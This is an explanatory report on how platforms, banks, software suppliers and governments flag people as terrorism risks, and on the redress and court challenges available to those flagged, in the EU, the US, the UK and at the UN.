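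The ruling is even less likely to apply to intelligence services. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and neither privacy law applies to activities outside the scope of EU law. The ruling would therefore probably not apply at all to a danger ranking that a domestic intelligence service calculated and used for its own surveillance. Lavender and the Israeli agency's model are outside EU jurisdiction in any case.

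Even where the ruling's logic applies, someone has to prove that officials draw strongly on the score. That would be difficult for passenger screening, where officers reject most flags, and the evidence for other systems is usually secret. A watchlist entry that an agent wrote by hand would not qualify, even if everyone else acts on it automatically, because no software produced the judgement in it.

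Private companies are the most likely to be affected, because the GDPR does apply to them. If a bank turns away a customer because a supplier's software has rated him a terrorist-financing risk, the supplier's score might itself count as the automated decision. The bank could reply that the law obliges it to screen customers, and the GDPR allows national law to authorise automated decisions. A court would then have to decide whether that law authorised this one and adequately protected the customer.

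## What do private companies decide?

Private companies judge what counts as a terrorist risk or extremist content, without any official taking part, when a bank turns away a customer as a terrorist-financing risk or a social media company removes a post as extremist. Software suppliers have a less visible influence through their choices about how a police database sorts people. States asked for much of this, and they can punish companies that do too little. But someone who loses an account or a post usually has to challenge the decision with the company, under the company's own rules.

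### How one platform's judgement reaches another

Large platforms use their own tools to find most of the terrorist material they remove, and they remove it under their own terms of service, according to *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a study by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). FRA interviewed 62 officials, company staff and outside experts for the study. One of the main tools is the hash, a string of digits that software calculates from a file and that can be used to identify it.

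Platforms mostly use perceptual hashes for images and video. Two pictures that look alike get similar hashes, so the software can recognise a copy that somebody has cropped or saved in another format. The company has to choose how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. Suppose each hash has 256 binary digits and the company allows up to 30 to differ. If it allowed only five, it would miss many altered copies, and if it allowed 80, it would start matching unrelated pictures.

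The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that four companies founded in 2017, runs a database through which its members share hashes. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes the steps. A member finds a video it considers terrorist, calculates the hash and adds it to the database with a label. The member does not add the video itself or the details of whoever posted it. When a user uploads a copy to another member's service, that service calculates the copy's hash and finds the match in the database.

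GIFCT says that a match triggers no automatic removal, and its diagram shows the company that finds a match sending the file to a human reviewer. FRA reports that platforms take down hash matches automatically, and one company employee told it that software blocks people from uploading the same material again. Both accounts can be right, because the database deletes nothing itself but a member can set its own software to delete every match. In that case, a reviewer at the company that shared the hash has in effect decided for the other company, whose staff never see the file.

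Blocking copies without human review is mostly a good thing when the footage shows a massacre. After the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, which the attacker streamed live, platforms had to deal with a huge number of copies, and few people would want a moderator to watch each one before blocking it. The database holds about 91,000 hashes for that attack and about 120,000 for a filmed killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022. At the end of 2025 it held roughly 2.4 million hashes but only about 408,000 distinct items, presumably because people keep altering the same files to get them past the filters.

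Problems arise when the first judgement was wrong, or was right for one use of the file and wrong for another. A hash identifies a video, but it can't show whether the person posting it is a recruiter, a journalist or a lawyer collecting evidence of war crimes. Members can comment on each other's hashes, but only about 2% of hashes had any feedback by the end of 2025. Most of that feedback agreed with the original label, but this is weak evidence that the labels are reliable because the hashes weren't a random sample. Companies also delete the original files after a while to comply with privacy law. If a member deletes a file but leaves its hash in place, a later reviewer has nothing to check, because nobody can turn a hash back into a picture.

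### Who defines terrorist content

At first the database covered only material from groups on the UN Security Council's list of al-Qaida and Islamic State entities, so states decided which groups it covered. The Christchurch attack exposed a weakness in this approach because the attacker belonged to no listed group. In 2019 GIFCT added attackers' footage of their own violence, and after a review in 2021 it added manifestos and branded propaganda. It also began to label material by what it does, regardless of who made it. Van den Meerssche notes that GIFCT's director of technology had criticised the UN list for carrying over the political biases of past counter-terrorism.

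About 92% of the hashes now carry one of these behavioural labels. Three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for credible threats of an imminent attack. Glorification, the most common label, probably also requires the most judgement, because a song about a dead fighter could be propaganda, mourning or both, whereas a bomb-making manual is fairly easy to recognise.

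EU law defines terrorist content more narrowly. Regulation 2021/784 covers glorification only where it advocates terrorist offences and so creates a danger that someone will commit one. It exempts material published for journalism, education, art or research, and requires an assessment of the "true purpose" of publication. Software that only compares hashes cannot make that assessment. Companies may still remove whatever their terms forbid, and those terms usually forbid much more than the law does.

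No parliament or court approved GIFCT's categories, though GIFCT consulted governments and outside groups about them. Member companies sit on its Operating Board, which must also approve the use of the database for footage from a new attack. Individual companies can change their own definitions even faster. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in one sentence of its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would remove QAnon and Antifa content only when it came with signs of a threat. The rule may be sensible, but if a government had changed what people could say about two political movements, opponents could have demanded a debate or gone to court.

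### The one-hour rule

Under Regulation 2021/784, an authority in any member state can order a hosting service (a company that stores and publishes what its users post) to remove terrorist content throughout the EU within one hour. The order must give the exact address of the content and explain why it is terrorist. If the authority has never sent the company an order before, it must normally explain the procedure to the company 12 hours in advance.

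The company is expected to remove the post without first assessing the content, and can object afterwards. It can ask for clarification before removal only if the order contains an obvious error or too little information. Responsibility is fairly clear because an official made the decision, gave reasons and can be challenged in court. If the order comes from another country, the company or the user also has 48 hours to ask the authority where the company is based to examine it, and that authority has 72 hours to reply.

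Under a second power, which has a wider effect, an authority can find that a service is "exposed" to terrorist content, for example because it has received two final orders within a year. That is a very low threshold for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The service must then take measures to keep such content off. Coimisiún na Meán (2025), Ireland's media regulator, which oversees platforms with their European base there, made this finding against TikTok, X and Instagram in November 2024 and Facebook in December.

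The Regulation lets the company choose its measures and expressly does not require automated tools. A company that uses them must provide safeguards such as human oversight. But the measures have to work, and a very large platform can hardly search its uploads without such tools. Officials can require a company to do more, but the company decides what its software looks for and how many staff check the results.

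### Requests that are not quite voluntary

Police seldom need the one-hour order. They can instead send a referral, which asks a company to consider whether a post breaks its own terms. Germany's federal criminal police issued 245 orders in 2025, about half as many as in 2024, but sent 29,792 referrals, according to the *Transparency Report as per Article 8 of the Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026) by the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator that enforces the rules in Germany. Companies removed the content in 93% of cases. The police had sent only 7,240 referrals in 2023, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office*.

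A referral needs no formal statement of reasons, and the Regulation's safeguards do not apply to it. If the company removes the post, the decision is formally its own. But the German police check after two working days whether suspected terrorist content is still online, and can issue a removal order if it is. Several officials told FRA that this threat made companies more responsive, and some saw this as the whole purpose of the Regulation. A company that trusts the police, or has nobody who knows the subject, may remove the post without properly reviewing it.

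The police have reasonable arguments for working this way. Referrals are quicker to write and also cover content that is criminal without being terrorist, which may account for many of the 29,792. Half of the company staff whom FRA interviewed preferred them too. Still, the police withdrew all six of the German orders that drew an objection in 2025. That puts the error rate at no less than 2.4% (six of 245), because other mistaken orders may have gone unchallenged. If the police were wrong equally often in the 27,772 referrals that led to removal, about 680 posts were removed by mistake, and the people who posted them had no order to object to.

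The requests also focus mainly on jihadist content, which accounted for about 84% of the orders that authorities sent through Europol's shared platform up to March 2025. Right-wing extremism accounted for about 13%. Jihadist groups publish a great deal, and their branding makes the material easier to classify, while far-right users often rely on jokes and memes that are harder to prove terrorist. The imbalance still means that Muslims and Arabic speakers bear more of the risk of a mistake. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel the company set up to review its decisions, found that the company's rule on the word *shaheed*, or martyr, restricted far too much speech. *Shaheed* was also the most common word in the posts that Ramati studied.

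### What the figures on mistakes cover

The error rates that companies publish depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, but 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives a more useful figure for the first half of 2026, an enforcement precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means that roughly one action in 11 or 12 was a mistake.

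Passenger screening could not come close to that precision, because its base rate is much lower. Meta's figure covers all its rules, including those on nudity and drugs, so the precision for terrorism could be higher or lower. Meta also said a software bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

Appeals provide a second measure. X left GIFCT in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work, and its *TERREG Report 2025* covers the complaints it received in Europe.

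| 2025 figures | Challenges | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| German police removal orders (245 issued) | 6 | 6 |
| Removals under required measures, services reporting in Germany (10,562 items) | 42 | 7 |
| X, enforcement of its policy on violent and hateful entities in the EU | 4,351 | 450 |

Only about 0.4% of the German removals led to a complaint. That could mean that nearly all of them were right, or that people did not know they could complain or did not think it worthwhile. X gave no total for its own removals under this policy, so the 450 successful appeals show that it made mistakes but not how often. X also brought four administrative or court challenges against the authorities and reported six reinstatements as a result, in a year when it received only 15 removal orders.

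The appeals may miss many errors because of how some companies handle them. Interviewees told FRA that the same moderator, or even the same software, sometimes judged both the post and the complaint. Some companies automatically closed appeals that nobody had dealt with within a set time, such as 48 hours, and left the post down. A platform may also block the whole account for a terrorism violation, so the user can't log in to complain. The first review is often hurried. Outsourced moderators may have 10 to 20 seconds for each item and a limit on how many doubtful cases they can pass to a specialist. Interviews can't show how common these practices are, but the Regulation requires none of them.

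### Why a bank closes an account

Banks have screened customers for longer than platforms have screened posts, and they do it in two ways. In name screening, software compares customers and the people they pay with sanctions lists. This works much like a watchlist check and has the same problem with common names and variable spellings. If a match is real, the law generally requires the bank to freeze the money, so the bank decides only whether the match is real.

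Transaction monitoring leaves the bank far more to decide. Software looks for patterns such as repeated cash deposits just under a reporting limit, or transfers to towns near a conflict zone, and raises an alert. An analyst then closes the alert or reports the customer to the state's financial intelligence unit. Terrorist financing is especially hard to spot this way because the sums can be small and the money legally earned. The payment for a hired van, for example, is the same whether the customer is planning an attack or moving house.

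In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for American banks, published some of the few figures on alerts. The 19 banks it surveyed had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so analysts dismissed about 96% of the software's alerts. At the median bank, about 4% of the reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The institute wants lighter duties for banks and had a reason to publicise low numbers, but Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) similarly found that authorities in the EU investigated only about a tenth of reports further. A report without a follow-up may still be useful, since police may find it in a database years later. These figures cover all financial crime, and the share of alerts that concern a real terrorist must be far smaller.

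Banks keep reporting despite the volume. American businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit. Penalties are a large part of the reason. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after leaving roughly 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years. The case was about money laundering, but the same departments, often using the same software, also look for terrorist financing. American law also protects banks from lawsuits by customers they have reported, even if the suspicion turns out to be unfounded.

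The bank must not tell the customer about the report. This ban on "tipping off" makes sense because a real suspect who learned of the report could move the money or run. But it also makes it hard for the bank to clear up a misunderstanding by asking the customer directly, and an innocent customer never gets to answer the suspicion.

Closing an account is often cheaper for a bank than reviewing the alerts it generates. Suppose a customer brings in $80 a year and each alert costs the bank $50 in staff time. Two alerts a year make him unprofitable, even if both are false, and there is always a slight chance that the bank will be fined over him. American police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open so that they can watch it, but FinCEN's guidance leaves that decision to the bank. A closure can therefore harm an investigation as well as an innocent customer, and in both cases the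 bank makes the final decision rather than an official.

In July 2014 HSBC told Finsbury Park Mosque in London that it was closing the mosque's account because providing it now fell outside the bank's "risk appetite". The mosque had once been notorious for the extremist preacher Abu Hamza, but new trustees had taken it over in 2005. The mosque later learned from journalists that World-Check, a database banks use to vet customers, had placed it in the terrorism category. HSBC never said that it had relied on the entry, but any other bank that used World-Check could have found it. The database's owner, Thomson Reuters, apologised in court in 2017 and paid £10,000 in damages.

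For accounts opened from 28 April 2026, new British rules generally require a bank to give 90 days' notice of closure and a specific reason. Exceptions apply when the bank suspects serious crime or the law forbids an explanation, the situations most likely to arise in a terrorism case.

### Suspicion along a chain

The political scientist Marieke de Goede follows a payment through this system in *The Chain of Security* (2018). A bank picks out a transaction, a financial intelligence unit combines it with other data, police or prosecutors act on the result, and a court may eventually receive it as evidence. She borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's idea that each step translates what it passes on. A commercial record becomes a security fact, and no link in the chain produces that fact alone.

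Suppose a nurse sends $300 a month to a cousin in a Turkish town near the Syrian border. The bank's software registers regular payments to a high-risk area. The analyst, who is not allowed to ask her about a report, writes that the purpose is unclear. The intelligence unit notices that someone else under suspicion has paid the same money-transfer agent. By the time the file reaches a police officer, it describes her as a person with a financial link to a suspect. Every statement in the file is true, but it doesn't mention that the money goes to her cousin.

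Each office in the chain may also add information that clears someone, and the figures suggest that most reports go no further. De Goede's analysis is better at explaining how suspicion is created than at measuring how often it is wrong. It does show why each participant can feel that someone else makes the decision. The bank says it only reported, and the police say they only acted on a report. If the bank meanwhile closes the nurse's account, it stays closed even if every later office finds no grounds for suspicion.

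### What software suppliers choose

World-Check sold banks a finished judgement about the mosque. Companies that supply data-analysis software to police and security agencies usually sell a way to join up records the agency already holds. The agency decides whom to search for, but the software needs a data model that defines what counts as a person, an event or a link between two people. If the standard settings create an "associate" link whenever two people have shared an address, a student's former flatmates are recorded as her associates, and an analyst may never ask where the label came from.

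In April 2025 ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, agreed to pay the American company Palantir about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. In its published justification, the agency asked for tools to help select people for arrest, track those who leave the country voluntarily and manage cases through to deportation. Its priorities included violent criminals, gang members and people who had overstayed a visa. This is mainly immigration work, but it overlaps with counter-terrorism because two months earlier the State Department had designated several gangs, including Tren de Aragua and MS-13, as foreign terrorist organisations.

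ICE set those priorities, so Palantir does not decide whom the agency arrests. Palantir has long maintained that its customers control their data and make the decisions. But someone has to translate "gang member" into search criteria. The test could be a conviction for a gang crime, a tattoo, or a number in a suspect's phone, and the choice could change the list by thousands of names. An official may make that choice, or an engineer may propose it and an official accept it because the demonstration looked good. The contract papers alone do not show which happened.

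The agency also awarded the work without a competition because, it said, no other company could deliver in time. This was probably true, since Palantir had supplied the agency's case-management system for over a decade. But each year of use also makes the agency more dependent on the supplier, because the supplier's categories become harder to replace. Consultants can influence decisions even earlier. Van den Meerssche points out that the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte drafted the European Commission's strategic report on AI in borders and security, and that the RAND Corporation wrote a similar one for Frontex. The Commission's report suggested that software might group applicants by a "learned" similarity instead of fixed indicators. Such reports are not binding, but they affect what officials think they can buy.

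Suppliers can also limit what a court sees. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about a reoffending score, the company treated its formula as a trade secret, so neither the defendant nor the judge knew how it weighed his answers. Before signing a contract, a security agency can avoid this by insisting on access to the formula, the settings and a log of every search. An agency that has used one supplier for ten years is in a weak position to insist on these terms. Germany's constitutional court has limited the purposes for which police may run this kind of analysis, but that does not by itself allow anyone to inspect the software.

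### The companies' defence

Companies argue that they did not ask for this role, since states wrote the duties, compiled the sanctions lists and set the fines, and a platform or bank that refuses to take part breaks the law. This is largely fair. Companies also have more reason to remove too much than too little, because they face penalties for the terrorist content or payments they miss and usually none for the innocent customers they remove. To counter this, the Regulation requires platforms to respect free expression, but some of the officials who would check a platform's measures told FRA that they lacked the training to assess fundamental rights, or that national law did not give them that task.

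Legal duties justify companies' decision to act much better than they justify how companies act. No law required a platform to give moderators 10 seconds to make a decision, let appeals expire unread or delete every hash match without reviewing it. Those choices save money. A bank that closes accounts because reviewing them costs too much has made a commercial decision, even if regulation raised the cost.

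States benefit from the arrangement too. A police force can get content removed without signing a decision, and if the user complains, the police can refer them to the company, which can cite its terms. One remedy would be to require the police to give reasons for each referral, as they must for an order, and to share those reasons with the user unless doing so would harm an investigation. At ten minutes each, writing reasons for Germany's 29,792 referrals would have taken about 5,000 hours, or a year's work for three officers. Difficult cases would take longer, and the police might send fewer requests as a result.

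## What can a flagged person find out and challenge?

Written reasons help a flagged person only if she receives them and can put her answer to somebody with the power to change the result. A real challenge needs five things:

1. Notice. She has to know that someone has flagged her, and preferably which agency or system did it.
2. Reasons. Nobody can answer "you are a threat". She can answer "you attended a training camp in March 2011", for instance with payslips from the job she was doing that month.
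3. Access to the evidence, for her or for somebody acting on her behalf. An informant may be lying, or may have meant another person.
4. An independent decider, outside the agency that made the entry, who can order a change.
5. Correction of every copy, including those that other agencies, companies and governments hold.

Rahinah Ibrahim got most of these in the end, but it took her nine years and a trial.

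### The American redress programme

In the United States, a traveller who keeps getting stopped can complain to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which TSA runs for the Department of Homeland Security. If the complaint involves the terrorist watchlist, the Threat Screening Center reviews the entry with the agencies responsible for it. The traveller then gets a letter, and how much she learns from it depends mainly on whether she is a US person who was unable to board a flight because of the No Fly List.

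| What a challenge needs | US persons on the No Fly List who were denied boarding | Other people on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The department confirms the listing | The department neither confirms nor denies it |
| Reasons | On request, the criterion they meet and, where the government thinks it safe, an unclassified summary | None |
| Evidence | Nothing beyond the summary | None |
| Decider | TSA's administrator, on the centre's recommendation, then a federal appeals court | The centre, with the agencies behind the entry |
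| Correction | Removal from the No Fly List, but not necessarily from the wider watchlist | Removal or a downgrade, without confirmation |

Even people who get the better treatment can be told little that they can answer. *Long v. Bondi* (2025), a Fourth Circuit decision, recounts the case of Saadiq Long, an American who served in the Air Force for nearly eleven years and converted to Islam while stationed in Turkey. In 2012 he tried to fly to the United States to see his sick mother, and an airline representative told him he was on the No Fly List. When he later went through the redress process, the department gave him two reasons: that he had "participated in training" that might make him a threat, and that his arrest in November 2015 in Gaziantep, a Turkish city near the Syrian border, was of concern.

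The first reason included no place, date or type of training, so Long could hardly disprove it. The second cannot explain the original ban, which came three years before the arrest. The government may have had better reasons that it could not safely share. Long replied in writing, and in April 2019 a senior TSA official concluded that he belonged on the list.

That official had limited independence, because TSA works from the recommendation of the centre that keeps the list. An appeals court is independent and can read the classified file, but it does so without the traveller present.

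GAO reported that a traveller who writes to her member of Congress will end up in the redress process anyway. Agencies usually respond to a freedom of information request by refusing to confirm that any record exists. Inspectors general can investigate a complaint but can't give the traveller a remedy.

The process can also be slow. Between December 2021 and September 2023, nine US persons asked why they were on the No Fly List. By the end of that period, the government had moved one to a lower list and had not finished the other eight cases. GAO recommended overall deadlines, and it recommended that the centre reword its requests to the National Counterterrorism Center to ask for an answer, or at least a progress report, by the due date. It also recommended that agencies regularly review their 2007 redress agreement and that TSA start analysing its surveys of applicants.

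Even a successful complaint may not correct every copy of a person's watchlist record. Sacco notes that watchlist information goes to foreign governments and to certain private entities at home and abroad. Long alleges that a trucking company dismissed him after the FBI contacted it, and that a bank closed his account because of his watchlist status. If he is right, removing his name from a government list would not restore his job or his account.

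### What the complaint figures show

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that about 2% of people who apply to DHS TRIP match a watchlist record. In 2022, nine of 370 people who believed they were on the list were actually on it. GAO found a similar share for US persons. They made roughly 20,000 complaints in the period it studied, and 289 (1.5%) concerned the watchlist.

Repeated trouble at airports is poor evidence that someone is on the watchlist, because random selection, an old conviction or an immigration problem can cause the same delays. The government can fairly say that most complaints have nothing to do with the watchlist. But the figures don't show that the nine people belonged on it, or that officials treated the other 361 fairly, since screening rules may have flagged some of those 361 instead.

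They also leave out everyone who never complained. Of GAO's 289 complainants, 21 had been mistaken for someone else and the other 268 were on the list. The list holds just under 6,000 US persons, so only about one in twenty of them complained. The agencies removed 88 of the 268, downgraded nine and left 171 unchanged. The removal rate may well be lower among people who never complained, but if even one in ten of them were wrongly listed, that would be more than 500 people.

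### What the American courts changed

The No Fly column in the table exists because of a lawsuit. In *Latif v. Holder*, 13 citizens and permanent residents who had been unable to fly sued the government, which would not tell them whether they were on the list. In June 2014, Judge Anna Brown in Oregon held that the redress process violated their right to a fair procedure. The government could list someone on fairly weak suspicion, and a person given no notice or reasons had no chance to correct a one-sided file.

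That October the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the No Fly List. In 2015 it introduced the letters that Long later received. Some of the remaining plaintiffs argued that they were still entitled to full reasons, the underlying evidence and a live hearing. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the appeals court for the western states upheld the new process as applied to these plaintiffs. People who cannot fly therefore gained notice and partial reasons through *Latif*, but not access to the evidence.

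In *Elhady v. Kable*, nearly two dozen Muslim Americans sought similar protection for people on the wider watchlist, who can usually fly but may face long searches and questioning. A judge in Virginia ruled for them in 2019, but the Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling in 2021. It held that delays and inconvenience at airports and borders did not take away a liberty that the Constitution protects. It also rejected their claim about damage to their reputations, partly because the government does not publish the list, although this secrecy also kept the plaintiffs from answering the suspicion against them.

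*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) dealt with a different obstacle, the government's argument that taking the plaintiff off the No Fly List left the courts nothing to decide. Yonas Fikre, from Portland, Oregon, said the FBI had wanted him to spy on his mosque. The government put him on the list in 2010 and took him off in 2016, after he had sued, the ABA Journal's *Man who claimed US wanted him to spy on mosque can pursue* reported. The government then asked the courts to dismiss the case and promised not to relist him based on the information it had at the time.

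The Supreme Court unanimously refused to dismiss the case. Under the test set out in Constitutional Law Reporter's *SCOTUS Rules FBI Must Face Lawsuit Over No-Fly List*, the government had to show that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to happen again. Its promise did not show this. If Fikre had been listed for attending a particular mosque, he might attend it again next year, and that would be new information. Two justices added that they did not read the decision as requiring the government to disclose classified information as a matter of course, according to Papers, Please!'s *Unanimous Supreme Court rules that no-fly case can go forward*.

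Fikre's lawyer, Gadeir Abbas, accused the FBI of removing innocent Muslims from the list whenever they sued, to protect the list from scrutiny. These removals could also happen because a lawsuit prompts someone to read the file carefully. When someone who has already complained through DHS TRIP sues, the centre's redress office gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any new information, and the person may come off the list as a result. But the centre is supposed to review Americans' entries twice a year anyway, so if this is why people are removed, the routine reviews seem to miss things.

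Lower courts have applied *Fikre* differently. In April 2025, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., dismissed a case brought by Fahmi Moharam, a US-Yemeni citizen whom the government had taken off the list. The judges accepted that he would not be put back on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *No Fly List Removal of Yemeni American Moots D.C. Circuit Appeal* (2025). Four months later, the Fourth Circuit revived Long's case. The centre had removed him from the list during an earlier appeal, with a promise much like the one it gave Fikre, and in 2022 the court had treated his removal as ending his No Fly claims. When the court ruled in 2025, almost ten years after Long first sued, no court had decided whether he should have been on the list.

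The same ruling lets Long challenge his place on the wider watchlist. He is a truck driver, and TSA had preliminarily decided to refuse him two credentials, one for carrying hazardous materials and one for entering secure sites. The court found this injury concrete enough for him to sue. He still has to show that the government acted unlawfully, and *Elhady* remains an obstacle for people whose only complaint is about delays.

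Oklahoma City police had also stopped Long five times in about three months. He got a faster result from them than from the federal government. In February 2023 the department agreed not to stop him, or anyone else, solely because of an entry in the terrorist file.

### A suspected decision to kill

*Zaidan v. Trump* was about whether someone can go to court over a suspected decision to kill him. The plaintiffs were two journalists who believed the United States had put them on a kill list. Ahmad Zaidan was the Al Jazeera reporter labelled in the SKYNET slides, and Bilal Abdul Kareem was an American who said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in Syria in 2016.

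In 2018 Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claim. The slides suggested that the NSA had flagged him, but she found it speculative to conclude that this meant anyone had decided to kill him. She let Kareem's main claims continue because, in her view, a citizen could ask a court to protect his right to a fair procedure before his government killed him. The government then invoked the state-secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence if disclosure might harm national security. Collyer ended the case in 2019 because neither side could argue it without that evidence. In 2021 an appeals court ordered dismissal on a different ground, finding that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the missiles were American or aimed at him.

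The appeals court had a point, since many forces were firing in Syria that summer. But the government Kareem was suing had the proof he lacked. How far the privilege reaches is still uncertain. In April 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a ruling that federal authorities said would have seriously weakened it. Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026) reported that the government had wanted the justices to settle whether a judge must use the secret material to decide the merits before dismissing a case. The justices instead sent the case back.

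### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

European courts have asked more of governments. In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets to comply. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU measure as it applied to him, because nobody had told him why he was listed and so he could not defend himself or get a meaningful review in court. It gave the EU three months to fix the problem. The European Commission sent him a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, considered his reply and kept him on the list.

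Kadi sued again, and in 2013 the Court ruled that the EU needed at least one reason for listing him that was specific enough to answer and supported by evidence. If the EU wanted to keep evidence from Kadi, the judges could examine it and decide whether secrecy was justified. If the EU would not or could not show it to the judges, they would decide the case without it. The Court found that none of the allegations justified the listing. By this standard, the first reason in Long's letter would probably have been too vague.

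After the first *Kadi* judgment, governments had to obey the Security Council while their own courts were striking down the measures they took to do so. The Council created an Ombudsperson for the al-Qaida list in December 2009, largely in response to this kind of litigation. People who want to come off the list apply directly to the Ombudsperson, who collects information from governments, discusses the case with the applicant and reports to the committee on whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing.

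At first the Ombudsperson could not recommend removing a name, and removal required agreement from all 15 committee members, so a single government could block it. In 2011 the Council reversed the default. If the Ombudsperson now recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The Ombudsperson therefore has a good deal of effective authority despite having no power to give orders.

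The UN Ombudsperson is still not a court. She depends on governments to show her confidential material, and the applicant may never see it. Her mandate covers only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, so people on the UN's other sanctions lists have a weaker procedure. Correction is unusually good in one respect, because removal ends every member state's duty to freeze the person's money. But states can keep their own lists. The UN removed Kadi in October 2012 after he applied to the Ombudsperson, and the United States kept him on its sanctions list for another two years.

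### Lawyers who see the secret evidence

Britain has tried to solve the problem of access with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and challenge it on the person's behalf in closed hearings. Parliament introduced them in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights found that a man facing deportation on security grounds had no effective way to contest the case against him.

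Once a special advocate has read the secret file, she can't discuss the case with the client without the court's permission, and the government can object. Suppose the file describes the client meeting a recruiter in a café on 3 May. He may have been in hospital that day, but he doesn't know that the date matters, and she can't ask him where he was. She can still argue that the source is unreliable or that the government has hidden too much, but she can't easily use the client's knowledge of his life, which is often the best evidence against a mistake.

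In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered control orders, which restricted where terrorism suspects could live and whom they could meet. Following the European Court of Human Rights, it ruled that a suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give his special advocate useful instructions, even if the government has to reveal part of its case. The home secretary withdrew some orders rather than disclose more. Withdrawing them put the public at risk if any of the suspects were dangerous, but under the rule the government must either disclose enough of its case or lift the restrictions.

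The United States has a court with some similar features, the Alien Terrorist Removal Court. Congress created it in 1996 to deport suspected terrorists using classified evidence, but it first sat in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* explains that the judge examines that evidence in private and the person receives an unclassified summary, which the judge must first find "sufficient to enable the alien to prepare a defense". If the judge rejects the summary, the government can revise it once. If the revised version is also rejected, the hearing normally ends. In some cases, a special attorney with security clearance may challenge the secret evidence on behalf of a permanent resident, but may not tell the client what it is.

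A non-citizen facing deportation in this court therefore has one protection that an American citizen on the No Fly List lacks, because an independent judge decides whether the summary is good enough. In other ways the court is harsher than ordinary immigration proceedings. According to Just Security, the person cannot ask the judge to exclude unlawfully obtained evidence, and the government need only show that its case is more likely true than not.

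The first case was against Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old permanent resident from Fort Worth, Texas, whom prosecutors accused of supporting Islamic State. Michigan Public's *Alien Terrorist Removal Court holds its first-ever hearing after 30 years* (2026) reported that prosecutors gave some details at the hearing on 30 July 2026 after the judge, Joan Ericksen, pressed them, but much of the evidence remained classified. In *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's First Case*, Vladeck (2026) had predicted that the court would not be a rubber stamp, but seriously doubted whether removing people on evidence they cannot see is constitutional. Zada accepted the "alien terrorist" designation after consulting her lawyers, possibly on their advice, and gave up her residence. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project notes that any ruling on whether the court is constitutional will have to wait for another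 case.

### When there is no allegation to answer

These procedures are all designed for people who have been accused of something, but a screening rule flags people without accusing them. In the invented example of the student whose father paid for a last-minute one-way ticket to a funeral, every fact behind the flag is true, so she has nothing to deny.

The student can sometimes show that the data were wrong, for example that she booked three weeks ahead and the airline recorded the wrong date. She can also explain the trip. But if she objects that the rule itself is bad, her own story is of little use. She would need to know how many people the rule flags, how many of them turn out to be dangerous and whether it mostly catches one ethnic group. Only the agency could have those figures, and it may never have collected them. A challenge by an association, such as *Ligue des droits humains*,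 is therefore more suitable than an individual complaint, but then nobody looks at the student's case.

Scores are even harder to explain, because a model may have given someone a high score for resembling past attackers in fifty small ways, none of them suspicious. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 ruling about a credit check, the Court of Justice suggested that a company might explain an automated result by telling the person how different data would have changed it. That helps somebody who was refused a phone contract. In security, telling the student that buying a return ticket would have prevented the flag would help explain the decision, but it would also show an attacker how to avoid being flagged.

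The flag may also no longer be part of the case by the time the person gets to court. The Palestinians whom the Israeli agency's model ranked highly could argue in court about what a Facebook post meant, but not about the score that led agents to read it. If the law lets people challenge only the final decision, an agency can keep a flag out of court by using it just to choose whom to investigate.

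Deleting a false watchlist entry solves the problem, but deleting the student's flag leaves the rule in place, and the rule will flag her again on her next trip. An agency could exempt her once an officer has accepted her explanation, much as TSA's Cleared List protects people who share a suspect's name. The exemption should expire, because an attacker could earn one by making a few harmless trips.

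### What secrecy protects

According to GAO, the government defends its policy by arguing that confirming someone's status could expose the sources and techniques behind an investigation, and that a suspect who knew could change his behaviour or destroy evidence. This is true in some cases. For example, if only one friend knew about a plot, telling the plotter why he is on a list could reveal the friend as the source and get the friend killed.

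The argument for secrecy applies much more strongly to the reasons behind a listing than to the listing itself. Someone on the No Fly List finds out when he can't board, and American airlines print a code on the boarding pass of anyone selected for extra screening. An attacker can therefore take a harmless flight to test whether he is listed. The code doesn't prove that he is, because TSA also selects people at random, but he could learn a good deal from several trips in a row. Secrecy is most useful when a listing has no visible effects, for instance when police are quietly following someone.

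In its January 2025 report, the oversight board split over whether the government should notify US persons whom it repeatedly sends to extra screening. The majority supported notification, and Beth Williams dissented. According to Nextgov, she was the only member left on the board in April 2026, so nobody who had supported notification remained.

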